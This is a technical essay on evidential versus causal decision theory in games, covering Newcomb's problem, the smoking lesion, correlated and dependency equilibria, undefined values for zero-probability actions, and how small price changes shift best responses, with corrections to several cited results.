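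They also defined causal independence, as Dorst explains in *Counterfactuals and Causal Decision Theory*. A state is causally independent of the choice between two acts if it would hold after one exactly when it would hold after the other. The other prisoner's cooperation is causally independent of my choice in this sense. So the probability that she would cooperate if I did is the probability that she will cooperate, and the formula gives the column totals.

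Gibbard and Harper also kept conditional expected utility, but called it "value" and treated it as a measure of how welcome the news of an act would be. In their terms, the two actions have values of 1.6 and 1.4 and utilities of 1 and 2, where utility measures how well an action serves the agent's goals.

James Joyce, another causal theorist, instead used an operation called imaging. When we suppose that the agent cooperates, imaging moves the probability of each outcome in which it defects to the most similar outcome in which it cooperates. That outcome is in the same column of the price matrix, because the other player's move doesn't depend on the agent's. The cooperation row therefore gains 0.1 in its first cell and 0.4 in its second, changing from (0.4, 0.1) to (0.5, 0.5). Conditioning would drop the defection row and scale the cooperation row up to (0.8, 0.2).

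Other versions don't use conditionals. Brian Skyrms and Lewis each listed the possible combinations of facts outside the agent's influence and weighted them by their ordinary probabilities. In a game where players move separately, those combinations are the columns, so the result is again the same.

### What the causal values leave out

The causal values aren't forecasts of the agent's payoff. A contract that pays the agent's utility on condition that it defects is worth 1.4 at the market's prices, and a trader who bought it for 2 would lose money on average. The causal theorist can reply that a defector who receives 1.4 on average would have received 0.4 by cooperating against the same opponents. The value of 2 for defecting is useful only for comparison with the value of 1 for cooperating, and the difference of 1 is correct against every opponent.

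The same dispute arises over Newcomb's problem, where people who take one box usually end up much richer than people who take both. Causal theorists answer that the predictor has set out to reward irrationality, and that anyone who took one box could have had a thousand dollars more. They can agree that a rational person who knew the problem was coming would try to become someone who takes one box. Lewis, whom Price quotes, thought each side could consistently hold its position and called the dispute "a standoff".

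Price's own solution is to revise the idea of causation, so that an agent's causal beliefs are whatever properly constrains its conditional probabilities. He then favours taking one box in the most supernatural versions of the problem and agrees with the causal theorists in realistic ones. He expects experts to see this as a change of vocabulary. It would at least remove the disagreement between the two formulas, but we would still have to work out whether a game between similar programs is more like the supernatural cases or the realistic ones.

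Another difficulty is that column totals depend on how likely the agent is to take each action. *Two Notions of Best Response* lists Death in Damascus among the cases where a player's action carries information. In this case, Death predicts whether a man will go to Aleppo or Damascus and waits for him there. Suppose Death is right nine times out of ten. If the man is 99 per cent sure that he will go to Aleppo, the total for "Death is in Aleppo" is 0.99 × 0.9 + 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.892, so his causal best response is to go to Damascus. If he becomes equally sure that he will go to Damascus, his causal best response switches to Aleppo. On the evidential rule, both cities give him a one in ten chance of survival, however likely he is to choose each.

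Isaac Levi would object to the man's 99 per cent, because he thought people can't predict their own acts while they are deliberating. Joyce replied that they can, and that causal theory doesn't need such predictions anyway, whereas the evidential formula has the probability of the act in its denominator. Measuring these probabilities by bets is still a practical worry because, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a bet on one's own future act may influence the act, much as a thermometer can warm or cool the liquid it measures. An agent that consults market prices before acting can be influenced in the same way.

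### The smoking lesion

Critics of the evidential rule often use a medical case. Suppose smoking doesn't cause cancer, but a lesion causes both cancer and a craving to smoke. You would enjoy smoking a little and would hate to have cancer. "Everyone else" is now nature, whose two moves are to give you cancer or not:

| | Cancer | No cancer |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent smokes** | utility 0.1, price 0.41 | utility 1, price 0.09 |
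| **Agent abstains** | utility 0, price 0.09 | utility 0.9, price 0.41 |

Given that you smoke, the probability of cancer is 0.82, so smoking is worth 0.262. Given that you abstain, it is 0.18, so abstaining is worth 0.738. The evidential best response is therefore to abstain. But abstaining doesn't remove a lesion, so the causal view uses the column totals of 0.5 each for both actions. Smoking is then worth 0.55 and abstaining 0.45, because smoking adds 0.1 whether or not you get cancer.

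The prices here are the same as in the earlier example of two universes, where both players ran a cooperative program or both ran an uncooperative one, and in both examples a common cause produces the correlation. Still, most people find the causal answer obvious here, including many who would cooperate with a copy of themselves. Anyone who wants to smoke here and cooperate there has to find a relevant difference between the examples.

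Ellery Eells gave the evidentialist a reply that philosophers call the tickle defence. The lesion affects your choice through a craving, and you can notice the craving before you choose. Once you have noticed it, your choice is no further evidence about the lesion.

For example, suppose half the population has the craving. Of those who have it, 90 per cent smoke and 90 per cent get cancer, and of those who don't, 10 per cent smoke and 10 per cent get cancer. Within each group, smoking and cancer are independent. These figures produce the table above. But if you know that you have the craving, the price rows are (0.81, 0.09) for smoking and (0.09, 0.01) for abstaining. The probability of cancer is 0.9 in both rows, so smoking is worth 0.19 and abstaining 0.09. If you know that you don't have it, smoking is worth 0.91 and abstaining 0.81, so an evidential agent who knows whether they have the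 craving smokes in either case.

This reply depends on what the agent can observe about herself. In the forum discussion *The Smoking Lesion doesn't really distinguish EDT from CDT*, one participant asks whether people can't simply check if they enjoy smoking, and another answers that they can in some versions of the problem but not in others. Lewis and John Pollock objected that some agents don't know their own beliefs and desires, and that a theory of rational choice should cover them too. Paul Horwich added that even an agent who knows her beliefs and desires may not know how they lead to her choice. If she isn't sure that she maximises expected utility, she can still learn something about herself from her choice.

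Eells answered Horwich with a version in which the agent keeps revising her probabilities as she deliberates. Howard Sobel argued that this still doesn't make the two theories agree in every case, and that where they do agree, the evidential theory gives the right answer for the wrong reason. Simon Huttegger (2023) developed the approach further for Newcomb's problem but, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, concedes that the theories may still disagree if the predictor knows more about the agent's decision-making than the agent does.

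That exception is important for programs. An opponent that has read an agent's source code and has more time to run it may know the agent's move before the agent does. Until the agent finishes its own calculation, its choice remains evidence. A craving is different because the agent can notice it before the calculation begins. This may be the relevant difference between smoking and cooperating with a copy, but it only partly helps the evidentialist. Eells thought his defence also led to taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. The more an agent knows about the causes of its choice, the less reason it has under the evidential rule to cooperate with a near-copy.

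### When both rules give the same answer

Once the agent notices the craving, the rows of its price matrix become proportional. *Two Notions of Best Response* calls such a matrix subjectively independent of player 1. The agent may be much more likely to take one action than another, but its forecast about the other players is the same given either action.

When this condition holds and every row mass is positive, the two rules agree completely. Since the rows are proportional, there is a single forecast q such that every row is p(a) = m(a) q. Substituting this into the evidential formula gives:

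EU(a) = u(a) · p(a) / m(a) = u(a) · m(a) q / m(a) = u(a) · q

Adding the rows gives column totals equal to q times the sum of the row masses. Rescaling these totals gives q again, so the causal rule uses the same forecast as the evidential rule and assigns each action the same value as that rule does. For example, with rows of (0.12, 0.08) and (0.48, 0.32) in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the other player's probability of cooperating is 0.6 in each row and in the column totals. Both rules assign a value of 1.2 to cooperating and 2.2 to defecting.

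*Two Notions of Best Response* describes subjective independence as necessary for a causal best response to be a correct approximation. That is too strong if all that matters is which action is best. With rows of (0.35, 0.15) and (0.15, 0.35), an evidential agent values cooperating at 1.4 and defecting at 1.6, while a causal agent values them at 1 and 2. Both agents defect even though the rows aren't proportional.

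The condition is necessary if the rules have to agree for every set of utilities. Suppose two actions a and b have different forecasts, so that some column is more likely given a than given b. Let both actions have utility 1 in that column and 0 elsewhere, then add a tiny bonus to b and make any other actions much worse. A causal agent chooses b for the bonus, while an evidential agent chooses a because the column is more likely given a.

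### Correlated equilibrium

Correlated equilibrium, which Robert Aumann introduced in 1974, allows for correlated play without giving up the causal rule. In the usual description, a mediator draws an action for each player from a joint distribution that everyone knows, and tells each player only her own action. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no player can gain by disobeying while the others obey.

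In Hawk and Dove, for example, two Doves get 6 each, a Hawk facing a Dove gets 7 and leaves the Dove with 2, and two Hawks get nothing. Suppose the mediator draws two Doves with probability 1/2, and each of the outcomes with one Hawk and one Dove with probability 1/4. A player who hears "Hawk" knows that the other heard "Dove", so the player gets 7 by obeying and 6 by switching. A player who hears "Dove" believes there is a 2/3 chance that the other heard "Dove" too. Obeying is then worth 2/3 × 6 + 1/3 × 2 = 14/3, and switching is worth 2/3 × 7, which is also 14/3. Neither player has a reason to disobey, and each expects 5.25. The symmetric Nash equilibrium is worth only 14/3, or about 4.67, to each player. Spohn found that the players can do better still in a dependency equilibrium, where they can reach 6 each.

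Let a be an action with positive probability, b any alternative, and c a move by everyone else. For each player, correlated equilibrium requires that

Σ u(a, c) P(c | a) ≥ Σ u(b, c) P(c | a)

where the sums run over all c. When every action has positive probability, dependency equilibrium requires that

Σ u(a, c) P(c | a) ≥ Σ u(b, c) P(c | b)

The left-hand sides are identical. On the right, correlated equilibrium evaluates the deviation b using the forecast conditional on the recommended action a, whereas dependency equilibrium uses the forecast conditional on b. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) sets aside correlated equilibrium because that concept ignores what a deviation would reveal about the other players.

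A player in a correlated equilibrium has already heard her recommendation, so she makes a causal best response to the forecast in one row of the matrix. Spohn's 2007 paper instead requires that her overall expected utility be at least what any fixed action would earn against the column totals. This weaker condition, known as coarse correlated equilibrium, suits a player who must decide whether to obey before she hears the recommendation. His examples also satisfy the stricter condition, which his later paper with Radzvilas and Rothfus uses.

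Multiplying the correlated inequality by the probability of a removes the division and makes it linear in the joint probabilities. The convexity argument then applies, so any mixture of two correlated equilibria is also a correlated equilibrium. The dependency condition can't be simplified this way because it involves two different row masses. *The GameTheory package for Macaulay2* (2025), which describes software for studying both concepts, defines the dependency condition with polynomial equations.

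In the Prisoner's Dilemma with rows (0.4, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.4), a player who hears "cooperate" expects the other to cooperate with probability 0.8. Obeying yields 1.6, while defecting against the same forecast yields 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 1 = 2.6. Defecting yields 1 more than cooperating whatever the forecast, so mutual defection is the only correlated equilibrium.

It would be natural to guess that dependency equilibrium is simply the more permissive concept, but Hi-Lo shows that neither set contains the other. Consider two distributions:

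| | Both High | Agent High, other Low | Agent Low, other High | Both Low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Certain mismatch** | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| **Shared coin toss** | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |

The certain mismatch is one of Hi-Lo's bad dependency equilibria. It isn't a correlated equilibrium, because a player who hears "High" knows that the other heard "Low" and can earn 1 by switching to Low.

The shared coin toss, by contrast, is a correlated equilibrium but not a dependency equilibrium. It is a correlated equilibrium because a player gets 2 by obeying "High" and 1 by obeying "Low", but 0 by switching from either. It isn't a dependency equilibrium because High is worth 2 by its own forecast and Low is worth only 1. Spohn and colleagues point out that it would be one if matching on Low gave as much as matching on High.

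The coin toss also shows an ambiguity in the price matrix. If a player has heard "Low" and expects the other player to follow whatever recommendation he heard, then her switching to High is no evidence that he heard "High". The recommendation plays the same role as the craving in the smoking lesion problem, and once an evidential player conditions on it, she follows it too. The two concepts differ when a row describes only the player's action, with no message that she sees beforehand.

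A mediator doesn't by itself rule out evidential reasoning, though. Meulemans and colleagues proved that every dependency equilibrium can be rewritten as one in which the players receive a recommended joint action. They use the dependency equilibrium's own conditional forecasts as the players' beliefs about deviations. In Hi-Lo, when the players are certain to mismatch, a player who ignored the recommendation "High" would have to expect the other to ignore hers as well. It would be odd to believe this about a stranger, but reasonable to believe it about a copy that receives the same input.

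Forges and Ray (2024) credit Aumann's 1987 paper with grounding correlated equilibrium in individual decision theory, in which each player maximises expected utility given her private information. Aumann assumed that all players start from the same prior probabilities. In *Coherent Behavior in Noncooperative Games*, Nau and McCardle (1990) replaced this assumption with a Dutch book argument, which gives correlated equilibrium a further defence based on betting.

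Nau and McCardle imagined an observer who bets against the players. They assume that a player who chooses action a over b will also accept a contract that pays her u(a, c) − u(b, c), where c is the others' move, and that is void if she doesn't choose a. They call an outcome jointly coherent if the observer can't combine contracts with one or more players to make a profit at that outcome without risking a loss at another. They proved that the jointly coherent outcomes are exactly those that have positive probability in some correlated equilibrium.

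A player who cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma would net 2 − 3 = −1 from the contract with the observer if the other player cooperates and 0 − 1 = −1 if the other defects, so she loses one unit either way. An evidential player would refuse this contract. She cooperates because she prefers 1.6 to 1.4, but that doesn't commit her to preferring the cooperation row when the other player's move is held fixed. The Dutch book works only against players who already compare their actions that way.

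## What an action is worth when its probability is zero

An evidential player judges each action by the forecast in its own row, so she needs a forecast in every row. If a row contains only zeros, the action's conditional expected utility is 0/0, which is undefined. This happens often, because a player who is certain what she will do gives every other action a probability of zero. Better knowledge doesn't help, because every action the agent won't take has probability zero under a sufficiently accurate description of the world, as *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) points out.

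For example, suppose an agent can walk to work or go to the tram stop. Walking is worth 1. Going to the stop is worth 10 if the trams are running and 0 if they aren't. The agent is certain that the trams are running and that it will walk:

| | Trams running | Trams stopped |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent walks** | utility 1, price 1 | utility 1, price 0 |
| **Agent goes to the stop** | utility 10, price 0 | utility 0, price 0 |

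The causal rule uses the column totals, which are 1 and 0, so going to the stop is worth 10 and the agent is making a mistake. The evidential rule can't use those totals, because all their probability comes from the walking row.

### Upper and lower values

*Two Notions of Best Response* deals with this by giving each action a lower and an upper value. If the row mass is positive, both are equal to the conditional expected utility. If the row mass is zero, the lower value is the worst utility in the row and the upper value is the best. Action a is then an evidential best response if, for every other action b,

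upper(a) ≥ lower(b)

Going to the stop has a lower value of 0 and an upper value of 10, while walking has a lower and upper value of 1. Walking passes the test because its upper value of 1 is at least the stop's lower value of 0, and going to the stop passes because its upper value of 10 is at least walking's lower value of 1. So an agent that is certain the trams are running still counts as responding well when it walks. Walking would fail only if the worst outcome at the stop were worth more than 1, for instance if the tram company gave stranded passengers a taxi ride worth 2.

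More generally, an agent that is certain of its action passes exactly when that action is worth at least the agent's security level, the most it can guarantee itself. This standard is low enough that an agent certain of mutual defection can pass in the Prisoner's Dilemma. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, it gets 1 from defecting, while cooperating has a lower value of 0 and an upper value of 2, so both actions are best responses.

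The causal best response always passes too when the agent is certain of its action. Let q be the forecast in the one row that isn't zero. If a is the causal best response and b is any other action, then

upper(a) ≥ u(a) · q ≥ u(b) · q ≥ lower(b)

because an average can't be above the best utility in a row or below the worst. The tram example shows that the reverse doesn't hold, since walking passes the evidential test and fails the causal one.

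The rule exists to allow for an infinitesimal change in the prices. An infinitesimal is a positive number smaller than every ordinary positive number. An action passes if some infinitesimal change gives every row a positive mass and leaves no other action with a higher conditional expected utility.

For example, we can move a small ordinary amount of probability, such as a millionth, from the walking row to the tram row. If it all goes to "trams running", then the trams are certain to be running given that the agent goes to the stop, and the action is worth 10. If it all goes to "trams stopped", the action is worth 0. Splitting it between the two can give any value in between. The amount moved doesn't affect these values, because it cancels when we divide by the tram row's mass. The walking row loses a little mass but keeps its forecast, so walking is still worth 1.

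An action therefore has its best chance when the new probability goes on the best cell of its own row, if that row was empty, and on the worst cell of every other empty row. If the action still loses, its upper value is below some rival's lower value by a non-infinitesimal amount, so an infinitesimal change can't close the gap.

*Two Notions of Best Response* compares the change to exploration, in which the agent tries the action in a vanishing share of rounds. But real exploration would produce one forecast for each action, while this rule lets the forecast vary with the action being tested. When mutual defection is certain, defecting counts as a best response on the assumption that a cooperator would probably meet a defector, and cooperating counts as one on the assumption that she would meet another cooperator. The rule therefore doesn't help an agent choose between them.

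### Limits and lexicographic probabilities

Spohn met the same problem when he defined dependency equilibrium, in which every action a player takes with positive probability maximises her conditional expected utility. In his 2007 paper, he calls the undefined probabilities a technical flaw in the simple definition and corrects it with limits. A distribution is a dependency equilibrium if some sequence of strictly positive distributions converges to it and, in the limit, every action that has positive probability under it has a conditional expected utility at least as high as that of every alternative.

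His example of Bach or Stravinsky shows how much the choice of sequence matters. Two people want to go to a concert together, but the agent prefers Bach and the other prefers Stravinsky. Each cell gives the agent's payoff first:

| | Other at Bach | Other at Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent at Bach** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Agent at Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

Meeting at Bach is a Nash equilibrium, and so is meeting at Stravinsky. Suppose both players are certain to meet at Bach, which leaves each of them with one action of probability zero. Here are two ways to approach that certainty as ε shrinks to zero:

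| | Both at Bach | Agent at Bach, other at Stravinsky | Agent at Stravinsky, other at Bach | Both at Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Lone switches likelier** | 1 − 2ε − ε² | ε | ε | ε² |
| **Joint switches likelier** | 1 − ε − 2ε² | ε² | ε² | ε |

In the top row, anyone who goes to Stravinsky will almost certainly be alone there. The other player's value for Stravinsky is 2ε²/(ε + ε²), which tends to 0, so he prefers the 1 he gets at Bach. The agent also prefers Bach, by 2 to 0. In the bottom row, anyone who goes to Stravinsky can expect the other to be there too. Stravinsky is worth almost 2 to the other player, so he prefers it.

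Since the definition requires only one suitable sequence, meeting at Bach is a dependency equilibrium. Spohn adds the condition that the zeros be "approximated in an appropriate way", and states without a detailed proof that every Nash equilibrium satisfies it. *Elliptic curves in game theory* proves this for all two-player games with two actions per player, using explicit sequences like the one in the top row.

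Spohn and colleagues later described two ways to specify the missing forecasts without taking limits. One is a lexicographic probability, an ordered list of ordinary probability distributions. The first distribution represents the player's actual beliefs, and each later one puts all its weight on outcomes that have probability zero under every earlier one. The forecast for an action comes from conditioning on that action in the first distribution that gives it positive probability. Halpern (2018), in *Lexicographic probability, conditional probability, and nonstandard probability*, compares this to holding a sequence of hypotheses about how the world works and moving to the next when an observation rules out the current one.

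For example, the list for the concert might be:

1. Both go to Bach, with probability 1.
2. Either player goes to Stravinsky alone, with probability 1/2 each.
3. Both go to Stravinsky, with probability 1.

The first distribution gives "the agent goes to Stravinsky" a probability of zero. The second gives it 1/2, and in all of those cases the other player is at Bach. So the forecast is that the agent would be alone at Stravinsky, and going there is worth 0. If the second and third distributions are swapped, the forecast is that both players would be at Stravinsky, which is worth 1 to the agent and 2 to the other player.

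The other way is a Popper measure, which Spohn and colleagues name after the philosopher Karl Popper. Conditional probabilities are usually ratios of unconditional ones, but a Popper measure takes them as basic. It can therefore assign a value to P(A | B) even if B has probability zero. For each such B, the conditional probabilities must form an ordinary distribution, and they must obey the multiplication rule:

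P(A and B | C) = P(A | B and C) × P(B | C)

Let A be "the other is at Bach", let B be "the agent is at Stravinsky", and let C cover every outcome. Both sides of the rule are then zero whatever P(A | B) is, so the actual beliefs don't restrict the forecast. The rule does require the probabilities conditional on unlikely outcomes to be consistent with each other. For example, if C is instead "they don't both go to Bach", the list above gives 1/2 = 1 × 1/2.

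Any such list can be converted into a Popper measure and back. Halpern shows that when there are finitely many outcomes, lexicographic probabilities are also equivalent to infinitesimal ones. Giving the three distributions weights of 1, ε and ε² produces nearly the same probabilities as the top row of the table of sequences. Limits, lists and infinitesimals therefore all express the same idea in a finite game. A list or a Popper measure has the advantage of including an explicit forecast for each untaken action, so anyone can see what the player is assuming.

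Equilibrium also requires the players to share these forecasts, which the rule of upper and lower values doesn't. The agent's rows and the other player's columns are made of the same cells. In a game with two actions each, this requirement makes no difference if one outcome is certain, because each player's forecast for the untaken action can still take any value. Every outcome that gives both players at least their security levels is then a dependency equilibrium. In Bach or Stravinsky, that includes the outcome in which each player is certain to go alone to their favourite concert.

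In larger games the players' forecasts can conflict. Consider this game, with the agent's payoff first:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 2, 2 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| **Centre** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 | 5, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 3, 3 | 5, 0 | 0, 5 |

Suppose both players are certain of the top left cell. Each passes the test of upper and lower values, because each gets 2 and every alternative has a lower value of 0. For the outcome to be an equilibrium, there must be a way to spread a small amount of probability over the other cells so that no deviation is worth more than 2 on average. In the four cells at the bottom right, both players have deviated and they get 5 between them, more than 2 each. In the cells marked 3, 3, only one player has deviated and gets 3. So however the probability is spread, at least one deviation is worth more than 2, and the outcome isn't a dependency equilibrium.

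(The game is adapted from Spohn and colleagues, who use it to show that reaching the security levels isn't enough. In their version, the top right and bottom left cells pay −1 to each player. A little probability on those cells is enough to make every deviation unattractive, so the outcome does qualify there, contrary to what they say.)

Even with this restriction, a great many outcomes qualify. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* concludes that the concept alone will do little to narrow what players should believe about one another.

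### A stricter limit

In *Dependency Equilibria: Boundary Cases and Their Real Algebraic Geometry*, Portakal and Windisch use a stricter definition that requires all of a player's actions to have the same limiting value, including those whose probability falls to zero. This extends the condition that already holds when every action has positive probability.

Both pure Nash equilibria fail this test. If the players meet at Bach, the agent gets 2, but going to Stravinsky can be worth at most 1 to the agent under any forecast, so the two values can't be equal. If they meet at Stravinsky, the other player gets 2 and can get at most 1 by going to Bach, so that player's two values can't be equal either.

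The strict definition rejects both outcomes in which the players meet but accepts one in which they are certain to miss each other. If the agent is sure to be alone at Bach, it gets 0, and going to Stravinsky is also worth 0 if the other player would then be at Bach. The same reasoning applies to the other player.

Portakal and Windisch say the strict definition agrees with Spohn's for generic games, which roughly means for all but exceptional choices of payoffs. That can't be right, because the agent's payoff at Bach would still be well above anything it could get at Stravinsky if the payoffs in this game changed slightly.

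They then loosen the definition by allowing sequences of numbers that aren't probabilities. Consider the following sequence, which still adds up to 1:

| | Other at Bach | Other at Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent at Bach** | 1 − 3ε | 2ε |
| **Agent at Stravinsky** | −ε | 2ε |

Dividing the bottom row by its mass of ε gives a "forecast" of −100 per cent for Bach and 200 per cent for Stravinsky. Going to Stravinsky is then worth 2 to the agent, the same as going to Bach. The values of the other player's two actions both tend to 1, so meeting at Bach now qualifies.

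The looser definition restores Nash equilibria in generic games, but it also allows outcomes that no real forecast could support. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it allows the agent to be certain to cooperate while the other player is certain to defect. The agent then gets 0, although defecting would guarantee at least 1. For defecting to be worth 0, the other player would have to cooperate with probability −1/2 and defect with probability 3/2. Spohn's definition excludes this outcome because the agent's payoff is below its security level.

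The three definitions give these verdicts on outcomes that are certain:

| | Spohn's limit | Strict limit | Limit allowing negative numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both go to Bach** | yes | no | yes |
| **Agent at Bach, other at Stravinsky** | yes | yes | yes |
| **Both cooperate** | yes | yes | yes |
| **Agent cooperates, other defects** | no | no | yes |

Spohn's definition is the best of the three for working out which outcomes reasonable beliefs could support, because it never requires a negative probability and doesn't penalise an outcome for being clearly better than the alternatives.

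### Forbidding zeros

Meulemans and colleagues avoid the problem by requiring that no action have probability zero, a condition they call a "grain of uncertainty". An agent that spreads its belief over many possible universes can easily meet this condition by including one in which everything happens at random.

All the conditional forecasts then exist, but the least likely hypotheses may determine them. Suppose an agent in the Prisoner's Dilemma assigns 99 per cent probability to a universe in which both players always cooperate and 1 per cent to the random universe. If it defects, it must be in the random universe, so it expects the other player to cooperate half the time. Defecting is worth 2 and cooperating is worth about 1.995, so the agent should defect.

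Now suppose the agent moves another 1 per cent of its belief from the cooperative universe to one in which both players always defect. If the agent defects, the probability that the other cooperates is now 0.0025/0.015, or 1/6. Defecting is worth only 1.33, so the agent should cooperate. This probability would be the same if both small hypotheses had a thousandth of their current weight. The small amount of uncertainty therefore guarantees an answer, but the answer depends on how the agent divides a tiny part of its belief.

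In the example with only the random universe, defecting stays slightly better than cooperating however small that universe's weight, but the two values become equal in the limit. Spohn's definition can thus let an action qualify in the limit even though it is worse at every step of the sequence. Spohn and colleagues notice this and suggest that perhaps the definition should exclude such cases, but don't pursue the idea.

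An agent's uncertainty about its own actions can also disappear over time. If it always follows the same rule and learns to predict itself perfectly, the probability of its other actions falls to zero. Meulemans and colleagues therefore add a "conditional completion", which defines the missing forecasts as limits of forecasts from models that still contain some uncertainty. For two copies of one agent, they use models that assign probability 1 − ε to mutual cooperation and ε to mutual defection, and take the limit as ε goes to zero. In each of these models, an agent expects its copy to defect if it defects itself, so both cooperate.

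Here the completion is part of the agent's stated beliefs, so the existence of some favourable sequence isn't enough. But those beliefs only have to agree with what actually happens. When both players cooperate, the completion "if I defect, the other will cooperate" agrees just as well with what happens, and it makes defecting worth 3.

### Choosing among the possible forecasts

One way to choose a completion is to follow the agent's beliefs as it deliberates. Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, argued that the limiting value of a rejected act is meaningful only relative to a model of deliberation. In his example, a "nice demon" predicts which of two acts you will choose and, if it is correct, gives you a reward of 1 for Act 1 or 2 for Act 2. You are certain that the prediction is correct, and you start out 90 per cent sure that you will choose Act 1.

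As you deliberate, the probability of each act may change, but the probability of a wrong prediction must stay at zero. If it could rise, someone could get you to give away a bet on a wrong prediction while you considered it worthless, then sell it back to you at a profit. So Act 1 is worth 1 and Act 2 is worth 2 while you are undecided. If you then become certain of Act 1, the limiting value of Act 2 is still 2, and you have chosen the act that is worse under the evidential rule.

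The rule of upper and lower values would accept Act 1, because the worst outcome of Act 2 is worth 0. To accept it, the rule has to suppose that the demon would fail if you chose Act 2, which you never believed at any point in your deliberation. Skyrms's approach is more demanding because it uses only forecasts that the agent really held. (The causal values at the moment of certainty are 1 for Act 1 and 0 for Act 2, so the two rules can disagree right up to the choice.)

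Even a forecast that the agent really held may be a poor guide to what would happen. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* describes an agent that is almost certain to take a poor action and will take the best one only if cosmic rays hit it. No action has probability zero, so the evidential calculation is well defined, but it can still rank the poor action first.

In the tram example, suppose the agent goes to the stop only when cosmic rays have disturbed its circuits, and that rays this strong also halt the trams 19 times out of 20. Going to the stop is then worth 0.5, and walking is worth 1. The forecast of 0.5 is accurate for the rare mornings when the agent goes to the stop, but it is too low for an ordinary morning, when the trams are running and going to the stop would get the agent 10.

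## How small changes in prices change the best action

An action has a conditional expected utility as long as its probability isn't zero. If the agent will almost certainly not take the action, that utility is a ratio of two small numbers, so a tiny price change can alter it a lot and make a different action best.

Suppose that in a Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent that cooperates gets 2 if the other player cooperates and 0 otherwise, while an agent that defects gets 3 or 1 in the same cases. Suppose also that the expected payoff of defecting is 1.5. If r is the probability that the other player cooperates given that the agent does, the expected payoff of cooperating is 2r, so cooperating is the best response when r is above 0.75.

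Suppose r is 0.76, which makes cooperating worth 1.52. For r to fall to 0.75, some probability has to move within the cooperation row, from mutual cooperation to the outcome in which only the agent cooperates. Since r is the price of mutual cooperation divided by the row mass, the amount depends on how likely the agent is to cooperate:

| Probability that the agent cooperates | Price of mutual cooperation at r = 0.76 | Price at r = 0.75 | Probability moved |
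|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.375 | 0.005 |
| 0.1 | 0.076 | 0.075 | 0.001 |
| 0.01 | 0.0076 | 0.0075 | 0.0001 |

If the agent cooperates one time in a hundred, a price change of a hundredth of a cent on a one-dollar share is enough to reach the threshold. A single pricing error can also reach it. In the bottom row of the table, overpricing "the agent cooperates and the other defects" by 0.00014 lowers the value of cooperating to just under 1.5.

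An equally small change can move r across the threshold in the other direction. If r starts at 0.74, such a change makes cooperating the best response for an agent that was 99 per cent sure it would defect.

### How far a change can move an action's value

The L1 distance between two price matrices is the sum of the absolute differences between their corresponding entries. Moving 0.0001 from one outcome to another is an L1 change of 0.0002, because one price falls by that amount and another rises by it.

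Suppose all utilities lie between 0 and 1. Let p be an action's row of prices, m its row mass and v its conditional expected utility. After an L1 change of size d, the row is p′ and the value is v′, and the new row mass is still positive. Since v′ is the average utility under the new prices, the sum of (u(c) − v′) p′(c) over all columns c is zero. The same sum with the old prices is m(v − v′). Subtracting one from the other gives

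m(v − v′) = Σ (u(c) − v′)(p(c) − p′(c))

Both u(c) and v′ lie between 0 and 1, so they differ by at most 1, and the right-hand side can't be larger than d in either direction. Therefore

|v − v′| ≤ d/m

No smaller bound holds for every row. Suppose a row has a price of 0.009 on an outcome worth 1 and a price of 0.001 on an outcome worth 0, so the action is worth 0.9. Cutting the second price to zero raises the action's value to 1. This change of 0.1 is exactly the price change divided by the row's original total price, 0.001/0.01.

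If the prices are coherent both before and after the change, the bound falls to d/(2m). The total must stay at 1, so the price rises add up to d/2 and so do the falls. An L1 change of d between coherent matrices moves a causal value by at most d/2, whatever the row masses, because the causal rule uses column totals and never divides by a row mass.

The first lemma in the companion post to *Two Notions of Best Response* gives a bound of this kind, but mistakenly prints it as 2d, without the row mass m. The derivation allows the numerator and denominator to each change by up to d. To a good approximation, this adds an error of up to 2d to the numerator, which must still be divided by m, but the last line omits this division. The derivation therefore supports a bound of 2d/m, which is twice as large as necessary but depends on m in the right way.

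The printed version fails in a simple numerical example. Suppose m is 0.01, d is 0.001, and the row's mass of 0.01 is split evenly between an outcome worth 1 and an outcome worth 0, so the action is worth 0.5. Moving 0.0005 from the bad outcome to the good one, an L1 change of 0.001, raises the value to 0.0055/0.01, or 0.55. This increase of 0.05 is 25 times the printed bound of 0.002. Reducing d doesn't help, because the actual change and the bound shrink together. The later lemmas apply the bound only to rows whose mass stays above a fixed level, so using smaller neighbourhoods of price points should repair those steps.

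The corrected bound also tells us when a choice is safe. Suppose the best action leads every other action by at least g. A change of size d has to be shared among the rows, so it can reduce the lead by at most d divided by the smallest row mass. The best action therefore stays best if

d < g × (smallest row mass)

When two actions are equally likely and one leads by 0.1, price changes smaller than 0.05 cannot alter which action is best. If one of the actions has a probability of only 0.01, the same lead is guaranteed to survive only changes smaller than 0.001. An agent can therefore be confident about which action is best only if the errors in its prices are much smaller than the probability of its least likely action.

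### What a small change can always achieve

So far we have an upper limit on the effect of a price change. The companion post's next lemma gives a lower limit on what the most favourable change of a given size can do. Let "best" be the highest utility in an action's row, and "next" the highest utility below that. Some change of L1 size d raises the action's value by at least

(best − next) × d/2

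or raises it all the way to "best", if that takes less. The proof constructs the change:

- If the row is empty, put any small amount of probability on its best outcome. The action's value is then "best".
- If the outcomes below the best have less than d/2 between them, move all of it to the best outcome.
- Otherwise, move d/2 from those outcomes to the best one. Each unit of probability gains at least the difference between "best" and "next". Dividing by the row mass can only increase the gain, because the row mass is at most 1.

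The same argument with the lowest utilities shows how far a change can always push the value down.

The lemma uses the gap between the best and next-best utilities because all of a row's probability might be on the next-best outcome. For example, suppose a row has utilities of 1, 0.9 and 0, and a total probability of 0.5, all on the outcome worth 0.9. Moving 0.05 of that probability to the best outcome raises the row's value by 0.1 × 0.05/0.5, or 0.01. If the 0.5 were all on the worst outcome instead, the same move would raise the value by 0.1.

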